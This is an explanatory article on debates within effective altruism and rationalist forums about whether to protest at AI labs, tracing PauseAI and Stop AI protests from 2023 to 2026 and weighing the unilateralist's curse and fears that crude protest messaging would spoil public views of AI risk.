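# Arguments within effective altruism and rationalist circles against protesting at AI labs

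## Who argued, and about which protests

Since 2023, protesters have gathered outside the offices of AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, to ask them to slow down or stop. Some of the most persistent objections to the protests came from people who also feared that these systems could cause a catastrophe. Both sides came largely from the effective altruism and rationalist communities, which overlap and had worried about AI for years before the wider public did.

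Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and to act on what they find. Its early causes included global poverty and factory farming, and the danger from advanced AI was added later. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a website about reasoning well that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Many people belong to both groups. Most of the argument took place in posts and long comment threads on LessWrong and its sister site, the EA Forum.

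On both sites, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total, called karma, helps decide how prominently a post appears. A "strong" vote counts for more than an ordinary one, especially when it comes from a user with a lot of karma. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so readers can reward a good argument while rejecting its conclusion. A middling karma score can hide strong disagreement, though newcomers tend to take it as the community's verdict. In the comments on *TOMORROW* (2023), a LessWrong post advertising a demonstration the next day, one reader explained a strong downvote at length. Another strongly downvoted the post, then switched to a strong upvote after thirty seconds' thought, while still worrying that the event would go badly.

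Few of these readers saw the labs as outsiders. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to EA, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. Several of the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 had long-standing connections to EA. The EA careers charity 80,000 Hours advertised safety jobs at the labs. A protester outside an office in San Francisco or London might therefore be picketing a friend's workplace or their own next employer. *The International PauseAI Protest* (2023), an EA Forum post promoting a demonstration, tried to lay out the case on each side. Its open questions included whether employers would discriminate against protesters, and whether they would even know who had protested.

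Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a 2025 article in a publication on AI policy, describes the AI safety movement's traditional approach as an "inside game" in which members took safety research jobs at the labs, government posts where they could influence legislation, or think tank jobs where they could lobby for caution. The outside game is public pressure from people without such positions, through marches, petitions, strikes and publicity. Much of the later argument is about whether a movement can play both games, as one person can in principle.

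### The two main groups

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. It campaigns for a pause, meaning an enforced international halt to training more capable AI systems. It proposes an international agency that would decide when developers could safely go further. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, so its protests consist of placards, speeches, chants and leaflets. Its national chapters form a federation, except for PauseAI US, which is led by Holly Elmore and operates independently.

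These are small organisations. Joseph Miller (2026), director of the British chapter, wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that it cost about £100,000 a year in early 2026. In reply to a commenter, he counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. London was the group's strongest city.

Stop AI, which activists in the San Francisco Bay Area formed in 2024, demands more than PauseAI does. It wants the US government to shut down OpenAI, close every other company that is building artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do), and permanently ban developing such systems. Its members practise civil disobedience, chiefly by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and accept being arrested for it. Objections to blockades therefore don't necessarily apply to PauseAI, and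 forum members who feared that any street protest would look extreme were making a broader claim than those who feared lawbreaking.

### Three questions that often ran together

People in the threads debated whether a pause is good policy, whether it is good to call for one in public, and whether outside a lab is the right place to do it. A single comment could shift between these questions, and people who seemed to disagree about protest sometimes disagreed about something else.

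*The International PauseAI Protest* separated policy from advocacy, listing seven sets of considerations about pausing and six about protesting for a pause. Much of the policy question depends on "hardware overhang". If training stops while chips keep improving and accumulating, a developer who resumes can suddenly use far more computing power than before, and capabilities may jump faster than anyone can study them. The post argued that someone might reject a pause for that reason and still welcome the campaign, because pressure could push companies to try harder on safety. Someone might also support a pause, because it could give researchers valuable time to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), but oppose the campaign, because it could turn the companies against anyone who raised the subject. The post took a firm position only on the current path, whose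 risk it called unacceptable.

The reader who strongly downvoted *TOMORROW* objected to public protest as a way of seeking change. Most of that objection would apply just as well to a march for a policy the reader liked, which shows how much a person's view of a policy can differ from their view of public advocacy for it.

Where to protest is another separate question. Someone may support a pause and public protests for it, yet prefer to protest at a parliament rather than a lab, because a company that stops alone leaves its rivals running and only governments can bind them all. PauseAI has protested at both. When a commenter on *TOMORROW* asked why the demonstrators opposed larger training runs but not better chips, the organiser replied that the event mainly targeted governments and that corporate campaigns over hardware might come later.

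Someone could also oppose a pause and still consistently join some protests at labs, because not all of them were about a pause. In September 2023, protesters at Meta objected to the company's practice of publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which nobody can take back once others have copied them. In June 2025, protesters at Google DeepMind accused the company of breaking its safety promises.

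Even the demand that labs back a pause was milder than it sounds. PauseAI usually asked chief executives to support one "in principle", meaning they would say they'd rather stop if everyone else stopped too. A company could agree to that and keep training its models. Whether such a statement would be worth having is a separate question from whether a lab should shut down its work alone.

### The protests, 2023 to 2026

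In 2023 a forum member proposed picketing OpenAI, and the response was largely discouraging. PauseAI's first protest followed in May, when a handful of people stood outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. The first protest by its British chapter, outside Google DeepMind in London, was smaller. Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that a fellow campaigner had organised it and that "there were just the two of us". PauseAI (2023) called volunteers to the UK government's Office for AI in Westminster on 29 June to urge the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to take the lead on a pause.

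The protest at Meta took place in San Francisco on 29 September 2023. Its organiser, writing under *TOMORROW* a few weeks later, reported good press coverage and put the cost of this event and the next at about $2,000 each, excluding her own salary. An attendee of the second event argued that a realistic figure would exceed $10,000, because most of the cost fell on the protesters, whose time the attendee valued at $100 or more an hour. Others doubted that a free Saturday should be valued at a working wage.

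That second event was the international protest of 21 October 2023, which PauseAI timed for the run-up to the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. *TOMORROW* and its comments listed seven cities in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. The demonstrators asked governments to ban companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and to apply the rules before training starts. They asked the companies to support this in principle. The same attendee counted some 30 to 40 people in San Francisco, where perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by noticed them in two hours. The attendee already knew about 80% of the participants from the local rationalist, EA and alignment circles, so the forums were at this stage debating whether their own readers should go.

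On 1 November PauseAI (2023) protested at Bletchley Park, where the summit was meeting, and called for an immediate ban on creating superintelligent AI. On 12 February 2024, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters after the company removed a ban on military uses from its policies. They demanded that OpenAI end its work with the Pentagon and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence. Stop AI began blockading OpenAI's offices later that year, and police arrested several of its members.

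By the middle of 2025, no PauseAI protest in Britain had drawn 50 people. A London demonstration in February 2025, part of another international day of protest before the AI summit in Paris, went especially poorly, which Miller blamed on having spent little time on it. He wrote that attendance always tracked the work that went into organising. If he is right, these numbers reflect organising effort as well as public feeling.

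The Google DeepMind protest of June 2025 came at the end of PauseAI's first conference, which had brought about 60 volunteers to London. The protesters said the company had broken its commitments about testing for risks when it released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Estimates of the crowd range from about 60 to 75, although more than 100 people had signed up.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. Others joined from as far away as India. Transformer noted that they addressed the labs directly rather than governments. Trazzi told the magazine that he had found an earlier PauseAI protest small and brief, and that pressure on a company comes from "coming every day" and being annoying.

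The largest march past the labs took place in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already does, and other grassroots organisations. Marchers walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people took part and that they wanted the chief executives to publicly support a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle, so the marchers focused mainly on the others, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also estimated 300 at the peak, and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards.

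It is less clear how many of them had come for a pause. Miller presented the march as the latest point on a rough exponential, with attendance at the British protests doubling about every seven months. A commenter pointed out that, by Miller's own account, the two groups had turned out in equal numbers. Counting only people who wanted a pause, the commenter got roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 at four protests over two and a half years, which is growth but not a smooth curve. Miller largely accepted this, though he thought 150 was slightly low because many marchers supported both groups. He said nobody should take the seven-month figure seriously as a specific number.

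Trazzi then helped to organise a march in San Francisco on 21 March, called Stop the AI Race. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) had announced its targets as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. About 150 people took part, according to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* (2026), an essay by one of the speakers. The marchers wanted the chief executives to say that AI was moving too fast and that they would gladly stop if governments solved the coordination problem. Most marchers seemed to the speaker to think it quite likely that AI would kill everyone, and most had stayed away from earlier protests such as PauseAI's. Leaflets and posters had achieved little, and virtually everyone came because they knew somebody else who was going, according to the essay.

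By the autumn more people had joined the protests, at least in Britain. PauseAI UK demonstrated at Downing Street on 15 September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and of researchers' warnings about extinction, and Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. The chapter then called a "March Against AI Extinction" in London for 21 November. Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that around 1,000 people came to demand a moratorium on advanced AI until verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls were in place. The count comes from a single short news report and is probably accurate to the nearest few hundred. It is still about three times the February crowd. If attendance had doubled every seven months, it would have been a little over 700.

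Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds more marched from the BBC's Broadcasting House to Downing Street. This time Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion organised the march, and the demands included curbing the growth of data centres.

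## Whether individuals should protest when most of their peers object

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a software engineer from Portland, Oregon, told LessWrong readers that the release and Eliezer Yudkowsky's articles had been a wake-up call. The engineer planned to fly to San Francisco in about two weeks and picket OpenAI's headquarters for a week, hoping to attract press coverage and recruit supporters. The engineer asked readers for money, contacts, advice and a place to stay, but they downvoted the post to about −30 karma. When the engineer continued with the plan in a second, more concrete post, a moderator removed it.

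The same moderator had approved the first post, despite doubts about the plan, so that the engineer could hear objections. In the comments, the moderator said that new users should not coordinate poor plans on the site, especially if they ignored the feedback, and urged the engineer to be wary of the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when well-meaning people can each act alone. The person most optimistic about an idea then decides for everyone, so harmful acts happen too often.

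### A bad plan or a bad idea

Much of the criticism in the thread was about preparation. One reader predicted that a week-long picket with no set hour would fail because people would turn up at random times, find nobody there and leave. Another wanted a concrete policy demand before considering joining, and disliked that the first person to volunteer could suddenly direct everyone else's energy. A third suggested that the engineer first gather a small working group, settle on one message, and work out who needed to hear it and who could deliver it. The engineer would choose a tactic only after that, and it might be an email campaign to officials. The whole process could take a few months.

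Better organisers can meet objections like these, and some soon did. PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) invited people to OpenAI's headquarters at 1 p.m. on 20 May. In the announcement, PauseAI called for an international AI safety summit, urged OpenAI to support a pause, asked participants to be peaceful and respectful, and expressed respect for the company's staff. PauseAI lists the picket among its past protests, dated three days before the one in Brussels. It is unclear whether the engineer from Portland was involved.

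The unilateralist's curse would apply even to a perfectly organised picket, because PauseAI's organisers could have prepared for a year and still have been the most optimistic of the many people who had considered the idea. The karma score doesn't show whether voters objected for this reason or because of poor organisation. One reader wished that posts, like comments, had a separate agreement vote, so that readers could reject the plan without discouraging a well-meaning newcomer. Given the weight of strong votes, a score of −30 may also represent fairly few people.

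### How the curse works

On the EA Forum, a poster asked why people who feared AI weren't using direct action, including civil disobedience, to win a pause. The poster listed tactics ranging from pickets and slow marches to roadblocks, occupations and sabotage of computing infrastructure. A commenter linked to the LessWrong thread and warned of the unilateralist's curse. The poster took this to mean that one responsible government might pause alone and leave AI development to less responsible ones.

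The commenter meant that a few people can go ahead with a protest that most of their peers expect to backfire. Suppose many LessWrong readers consider blockading OpenAI. Most conclude that it could do serious harm, for instance by making the company's engineers hostile to safety work, but a small minority think it would help and do it anyway. The commenter advised anyone in that minority to consult a larger group, listen to its arguments and think again, and leaned against direct action without rejecting it outright.

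The idea comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the Oxford researchers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg. The paper models N people who all want to do good and can each carry out some act alone. The act has a true value V, positive if it would help and negative if it would harm. Nobody knows V, so each person estimates it, with a random error independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, the chance that a given person wrongly favours a harmful act is p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

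Suppose an act's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical error is about as large as the harm. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring the act. Someone goes ahead 58% of the time in a group of five, and 97% of the time in a group of 20. This happens even though nobody is selfish, reckless or biased, because the person with the highest estimate decides for the group, when the average estimate would usually have been right.

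The size of the harm matters a great deal, as the same formula shows when V varies:

| True value of the act | Chance that one person wrongly favours it | Chance that at least one of 5 acts | Chance that at least one of 20 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

The curse is therefore mainly a problem with acts that are somewhat harmful and hard to judge. Few people would mistake an obviously disastrous picket for a good idea, so someone who cites the curse against a picket also concedes that reasonable people could think it worthwhile.

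The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If an act's true value is +1 and any one of 20 people can veto it, somebody will wrongly do so 97% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, a LessWrong post, applies the point to forums. If any one reviewer can suppress a post, the most pessimistic reviewer decides whether it stays up. The post also suggests that karma can guard against the curse, since a large majority will vote down something that only its author thinks wise. The moderator who removed the engineer's second post already knew the first one's score, so the removal was hardly a lone pessimist's veto. Removing a post also could not stop anyone from picketing OpenAI, as PauseAI's supporters showed in May.

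### What a lone optimist should do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They can share information and reasons until they agree, although disagreement often remains. Each person can also allow for the possibility of being the most optimistic in the group. Or they can keep their opinions but follow a law, a custom or a majority vote when deciding what to do, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". If they can't hold a vote, they can try to imagine how one would turn out.

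These remedies needn't stop good ideas. Suppose helpful and harmful acts are equally common, their true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and four people are able to act. By the paper's calculation, they do best if each acts only on an estimate above 1. An act worth −1 then goes ahead about 9% of the time, down from about 50%, while an act worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. If five people decide by majority vote instead, an act worth −1 goes ahead only 3% of the time.

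Careful reasoners might show some of this restraint without talking to each other. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong post, starts from the premise that my decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts. If nobody else would act, the others must all think the idea is bad, and I have probably missed something, so I should stay at home. But if everyone reasons like this and stays at home regardless of their private opinion, I can't infer what they think from their inaction, and I have to rely on my own judgement again.

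The solution is for optimists to act only some of the time. In the post's example, 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging the act correctly, and those who favour it go ahead with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formula, this group still carries out a harmful act about 43% of the time, compared with nearly 99% if they simply follow their impressions and below 2% if they take a majority vote. The engineer from Portland didn't have to guess what others thought, because they had written their views under the post.

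### Whether protests at labs fit the model

The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent, but forum readers see each other's comments and votes, and many have read the same few authors. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on 2024 surveys of about 250 EAs and 125 alignment researchers. In written answers, researchers described their field as small, insular and overly influenced by a few leading thinkers. If 20 people all took their opinion from one person, they would count as a single judge, and the chance of a harmful protest in the example would be 16% instead of 97%. But a vote among those 20 would also be wrong 16% of the time, so shared errors weaken the curse while also making the majority less reliable.

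A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post attacking the principle of conformity, imagined a guru whose opinion 90% of people adopt. That looks like a consensus, even if the other 10% follow many different teachers and all conclude that the guru is wrong. The commenter wanted people to form their own views freely but to draw on many views before taking important actions. On that advice, a forum should welcome arguments for a picket even if most of its members hope nobody will hold one.

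The model also assumes that everyone is pursuing the same good. Another commenter on the post thought this made the curse more relevant to effective altruists than to most people, since a shared idea of the common good had drawn them together. Effective altruists did broadly agree that an AI catastrophe would be terrible, but personal ties to the labs can make a protest look more harmful than it is without anyone noticing the bias. An organiser who enjoys leading a movement could be biased the other way. Either bias pushes a whole group's estimates in one direction, so a majority vote doesn't remove it.

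How much harm a few people can do depends on what they do. Two people with placards outside Google DeepMind were unlikely to change anyone's mind, for better or worse, unless reporters wrote about them. A threat of violence can do more harm. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's San Francisco offices and murder people. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but Transformer wrote that the episode raised questions about the pitfalls of building an activist movement around AI safety. The following spring, after an attack at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an interviewee told Fortune that people easily conflate the various groups.

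One person can evidently cause trouble for a whole movement, but this is weak evidence about peaceful pickets. The model describes people who share aims and limits but misjudge the effects of an act, and both groups had ruled out violence. Violence is also illegal, and deferring to existing law is one of the norms that Bostrom and colleagues suggest. No such rule forbids a lawful picket, so the argument against one has to rest on how the public, the press or the labs would react.

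Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody can undo the act. Their examples range from someone who spoils a surprise party to Thomas Austin, the landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague. A picket ends when people go home, so any lasting damage would come from what people remember. The EA Forum commenter thought an early protest about AI could set the tone for later ones, and that one more protest against fossil fuel companies was much less risky, partly because there had already been so many. By that reasoning, the worry about AI protests should have faded since 2023, because PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries in May 2024 and, by its own account, a larger global protest in February 2025. Another orderly march probably couldn't set a precedent now, though a new tactic still could.

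Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory but argues that institutions often keep the curse in check. For example, a chemist with a promising drug molecule should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. In Armstrong's view, the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing: with new technologies, in poorly regulated areas, and where there is a small chance of an extreme disaster. Future AI meets all three descriptions. Protest, by contrast, is old and familiar, and police, courts, critics and rival campaigners all limit what a misguided group can do. On this account, the curse is a more serious problem for the labs than for protesters, since any sufficiently optimistic company can build a dangerous system whatever the others think. Armstrong says large technology companies should consider the curse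 before releasing new products.

### Whether movements need people who ignore the majority

In the LessWrong thread, a supporter of the picket replied that most social movements start with a single protest that few people attend. That may be true, but movements that failed or did harm also started small, and people remember them less. The small beginnings of successful movements show only that early unpopularity doesn't rule out success.

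Bostrom and colleagues concede that history causes some difficulty for the principle of conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding or promotion. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also accept that, if other factors already make people too reluctant to act alone, the curse may bring the amount of lone action closer to what is best.

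This may describe AI protest in early 2023. Many people in the Bay Area feared what OpenAI was building, and any of them could have protested outside its offices. If even a sixth of them had thought it worthwhile and acted on it, such protests would have been routine. Yet PauseAI advertised its May picket as the first ever protest about AI safety. Either very few people favoured the idea, or effort, embarrassment and concern for their careers held most of them back. If the second explanation is right, these deterrents were already strong, and telling the remaining few to defer to their peers would have added another. The forums' discouraging response is consistent with either explanation.

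It is also unclear whose opinion an organiser should defer to. Bostrom and colleagues consider a vote among everyone able to act, but note the case for including everyone competent to judge, or everyone affected. Almost anyone can join a protest, and an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. LessWrong's voters were a small part of any of these groups. They probably knew more than most people about the labs, but few would have had any special knowledge of how the public responds to protest.

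It is hard to imagine how a vote would go, even within one community. AE Studio asked people for their own views and for their guesses about the community's, and they often guessed wrong. For example, most alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their colleagues did. More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The survey didn't ask about protest, but it recruited nearly all of its respondents through LessWrong and the EA Forum, so users of those sites who opposed a picket did not necessarily oppose a pause.

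Expert priorities also change. *Survey of AI safety* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. When asked which fields most deserved significantly more resources, they put advocacy among their top choices, along with policy work and corporate advocacy. Only 15% chose technical safety research. In the comments, one critic said the organisers had selected guests partly for their agreement with a particular circle, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and had then given them memos by some of its central figures. An organiser accepted that this could have had some effect but thought the critic overstated it. Advocacy is also a broad category, and someone could want far more money for lobbyists but still oppose protests at OpenAI.

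## The fear that early protests would spoil the public's view of AI risk

Any lasting harm from a lawful picket would come from what people remember of it. Some forum members feared that the public would first meet the idea of dangerous AI on a crude placard, dismiss it, and keep dismissing it even after hearing better arguments. This is often called "poisoning the well", a phrase that in logic means discrediting a speaker in advance but in arguments about protest means making an audience lastingly less willing to listen to later, better arguments for the same cause.

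Suppose only one of two similar towns sees a protest about AI, and a year later the same scientist gives the same careful talk in both. If the talk persuades fewer people in the town that saw the protest, the protest made people there less open to arguments about AI risk. If the talk goes equally well in both towns, the protest may have achieved nothing, but it did no harm of this kind. People may also remember the protesters as rude or odd and still accept what the scientist tells them. Whether their dislike of the protesters spreads to moderate allies (the radical flank effect) is a separate question.

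*The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014), an essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, describes one way this could happen. Hearing several weak arguments for a claim can make someone immune to stronger ones, just as cowpox, a mild disease, makes people immune to smallpox. In the essay's example, a Christian hears that Jesus is just a copy of the god Mithras, looks it up, finds that it isn't true, and takes the next atheist less seriously. The essay offers no data, and the example depends on the listener checking the claim, which few people who walk past a placard do. A protest would be more likely to have this effect if it made a definite claim that later events plainly contradicted.

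The fear rests on three premises: that first impressions of a new issue last, that protests give people a crude or false version of it, and that a cause can't recover from a false alarm or a partisan label. If people forget a protest within a few months, it hardly matters whether its message was crude or false.

### Whether first impressions last

AI risk was new to most people in 2023, but protesters did not introduce it to them. In May of that year, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI held its first protests that month, with very few people. Anyone who followed the news was far more likely to have heard about the statement than the protests.

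Since then, most people have formed their own impressions of AI, which they can weigh against a protest slogan they once saw on the news. In the survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 78% of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 67% said they had used it at least a few times in the past month.

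Early opinions about a technology may also fade. A LessWrong reader wrote in 2023 that people often oppose a technology while it is unfamiliar and come to like it once it is established. Holly Elmore, who was organising the protest at Meta, feared the same would happen with AI even as the danger became clearer, and so thought it was an important time to set policy. If they were right, first impressions would wear off whether good or bad, and advocates who waited to perfect their message might find the public less worried.

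### The wording of the Meta protest

On 19 September 2023, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023) invited EA Forum readers to demonstrate outside Meta's office ten days later. It called Meta's frontier AI models "fundamentally unsafe" on the grounds that Meta had published their weights, so anyone could remove the safety measures. It called on the company to stop publishing weights, take AI risks seriously and take responsibility for harms its models caused. The original version also told Meta to stop free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community, saying its Llama models had never truly been open source.

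Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected the next day in a comment that received 125 karma, slightly more than the announcement itself. Ngo argued that protests are adversarial and prone to backlash, so their organisers need to choose words more carefully than other people do. Ngo said that current models were nowhere near as dangerous as the systems most AI safety people feared, and that many people already dismissed AI risk because current models seemed harmless. A protest that called these models unsafe, Ngo warned, might sound like a complaint about chatbots saying bad things. Ngo suggested protesting against the policy of releasing weights, because of what future models might be able to do.

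Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that future releases would be more so. Ngo replied that this used "unsafe" in two very different senses and was "effectively a motte and bailey", a manoeuvre in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. Ngo expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm, and feared that in five or ten years, proposals to reduce existential risk would come with years of "baggage" from earlier claims about harm that had turned out to be false.

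Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, doubted that the public would notice whether protesters called a company's models or its policy unsafe. He thought most people would just conclude that the company's AI work was bad, which was enough to put pressure on it. In his view, precision mattered more later, when advocates drafted laws or negotiated with companies. He said that animal advocates had often won detailed policies by holding protests with much vaguer messages.

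Ngo and Johnston may both be right, but about different audiences. A passer-by who remembers only that Meta's AI is bad has no specific claim that could later be proved wrong. A legislator's aide or a machine-learning engineer may remember exactly what the protesters said about Llama 2, and advocates will need to persuade such people later. Both groups see the same signs, so careful wording is an easy precaution even if most people never notice it. Animal advocacy is also an imperfect comparison, because campaigners against cruelty object to something that is already happening and that people can see on film. Their vaguer messages are therefore less likely to look like a false alarm.

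Ngo and Johnston agreed about the open-source demand, which would have had protesters criticise Meta for not being open enough while asking it to be less open. Another commenter, Ben West, defended the demand by arguing that if Meta claimed its models cured cancer, critics could fairly object to the goodwill it gained, even if the policy they preferred made a cure less likely. Steven Byrnes replied that if Meta gave in and promised to take real steps towards curing cancer, onlookers would think it had answered the complaint, and would be baffled when the protesters came back a week later to say that this made things even worse. West found this persuasive. Elmore conceded that the point was "maybe too subtle for a protest" and removed it two days before the event.

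Byrnes's test works for other slogans too. "Stop publishing the weights" passes, because a company that obeyed would do what the protesters wanted. "Your models are unsafe" does less well, because Meta could respond by adding safeguards that anyone with the weights could remove.

*Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* also appeared on LessWrong, where readers found more ambiguities. One pointed out that Meta also released base models, which had no safety training to remove. Elmore hadn't realised this and offered to change the wording where possible. Another asked whether "AI safety" here meant stopping a chatbot from using a racial slur or stopping a superintelligence from killing everyone. Elmore replied that keeping weights private might reduce almost all AI harms, but that existential risk was the motive.

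Elmore described the protest as an experiment and admitted that the message had been harder to get across than expected, since even knowledgeable people needed a lot of explanation before they saw why published weights were dangerous. Elmore thus accepted part of the critics' second premise, that a protest can leave people with a muddled version of the issue. Ngo's remedy was to make the claim more precise, but Elmore favored a simpler demand. The next several events would probably call for a pause, which people could support for many different reasons.

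### What reporters passed on

Ngo had warned that journalists were likely to twist the protesters' words. Johnston disagreed, arguing that the media seemed keen to criticise tech companies. Three published items give a small sample of what happened.

The headline of the protesters' press notice, published by insideHPC as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), described the sharing of weights, rather than the models, as "fundamentally unsafe". This was close to what Ngo had suggested. The notice also mentioned the base model. But it mixed present and future dangers. It quoted an MIT researcher on the pornography and hateful content that people were already making with released models, and warned of the fraud and propaganda that Llama 2 and its successors would probably enable.

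The news site DailyAI quoted the forum announcement instead. It kept the line about Meta's models being fundamentally unsafe and the demand about more advanced models, but cut the sentence between them, which explained that anyone could remove the safety measures. The article also mentioned a banner that read "Don't open source doomsday". IEEE Spectrum, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, wrote of "potentially unsafe technology", which is milder than the protesters' phrase.

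Neither outlet badly distorted the message. DailyAI left out an explanation but included Elmore's statement that the policy would become more dangerous as the models became more powerful, which was the point Ngo had wanted the protest to make. The episode suggests that reporters may copy whichever version of a message is easiest to find, so correcting the press notice isn't enough if the first draft is still online.

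Meta later moved towards what the protesters wanted, at least with one model. In 2026 the software developer Simon Willison noted that Muse Spark, Meta's first release since Llama 4 about a year earlier, was "hosted, not open weights", so people could use it only through Meta's own services. Companies often have commercial reasons for withholding a model's weights, and there is no evidence that the protest influenced this decision.

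### Talk of extinction and concern about present harms

The dispute over "unsafe" was partly about which dangers to mention. Johnston thought that protesters who ignored the harms of current models would invite the complaint that existential risk is a distraction from those harms. Another commenter replied that polls already showed many voters were open to arguments about extinction. This commenter thought that focusing on lesser harms to avoid mentioning extinction could produce laws that addressed only those harms.

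Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. A control group saw no news headlines, and every other participant saw five with short introductions. Depending on the group, these were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

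Headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The main exception was the second experiment, where they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

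Alarming news about AI made people more worried about catastrophe, on average, and didn't make them dismiss the subject. This is modest evidence against the second premise. But the participants read headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, and people may react differently to a shouting crowd. Each person also took part only once, so Hoes and Gilardi couldn't tell whether anyone later became harder to persuade.

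Institutions might also behave differently from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, takes these experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals. It leaves open whether talk of future catastrophe affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A protest could leave voters as worried about biased hiring software as before and still lead a minister to spend time on superintelligence instead.

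### False alarms

Ngo worried about specific claims that events would discredit. Other forum members feared more broadly that if dangerous AI took more than ten years to arrive, the warnings of 2023 might look silly by 2028, perhaps just as the danger was becoming serious. Some readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish.

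A warning can be worth giving even if it will probably turn out to be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a disaster that nobody prevents does 100, and people heed a warning 80% of the time. If the chance that the warning is right is p, giving it prevents 80p units of harm on average and causes 1 − p, so it is worthwhile whenever p is above about 1%. Now suppose that a false alarm also reduces the chance that people heed the next warning from 80% to 72%, and that a real disaster comes later. The false alarm then does another 8 units of harm on average, and p has to be above about 10%.

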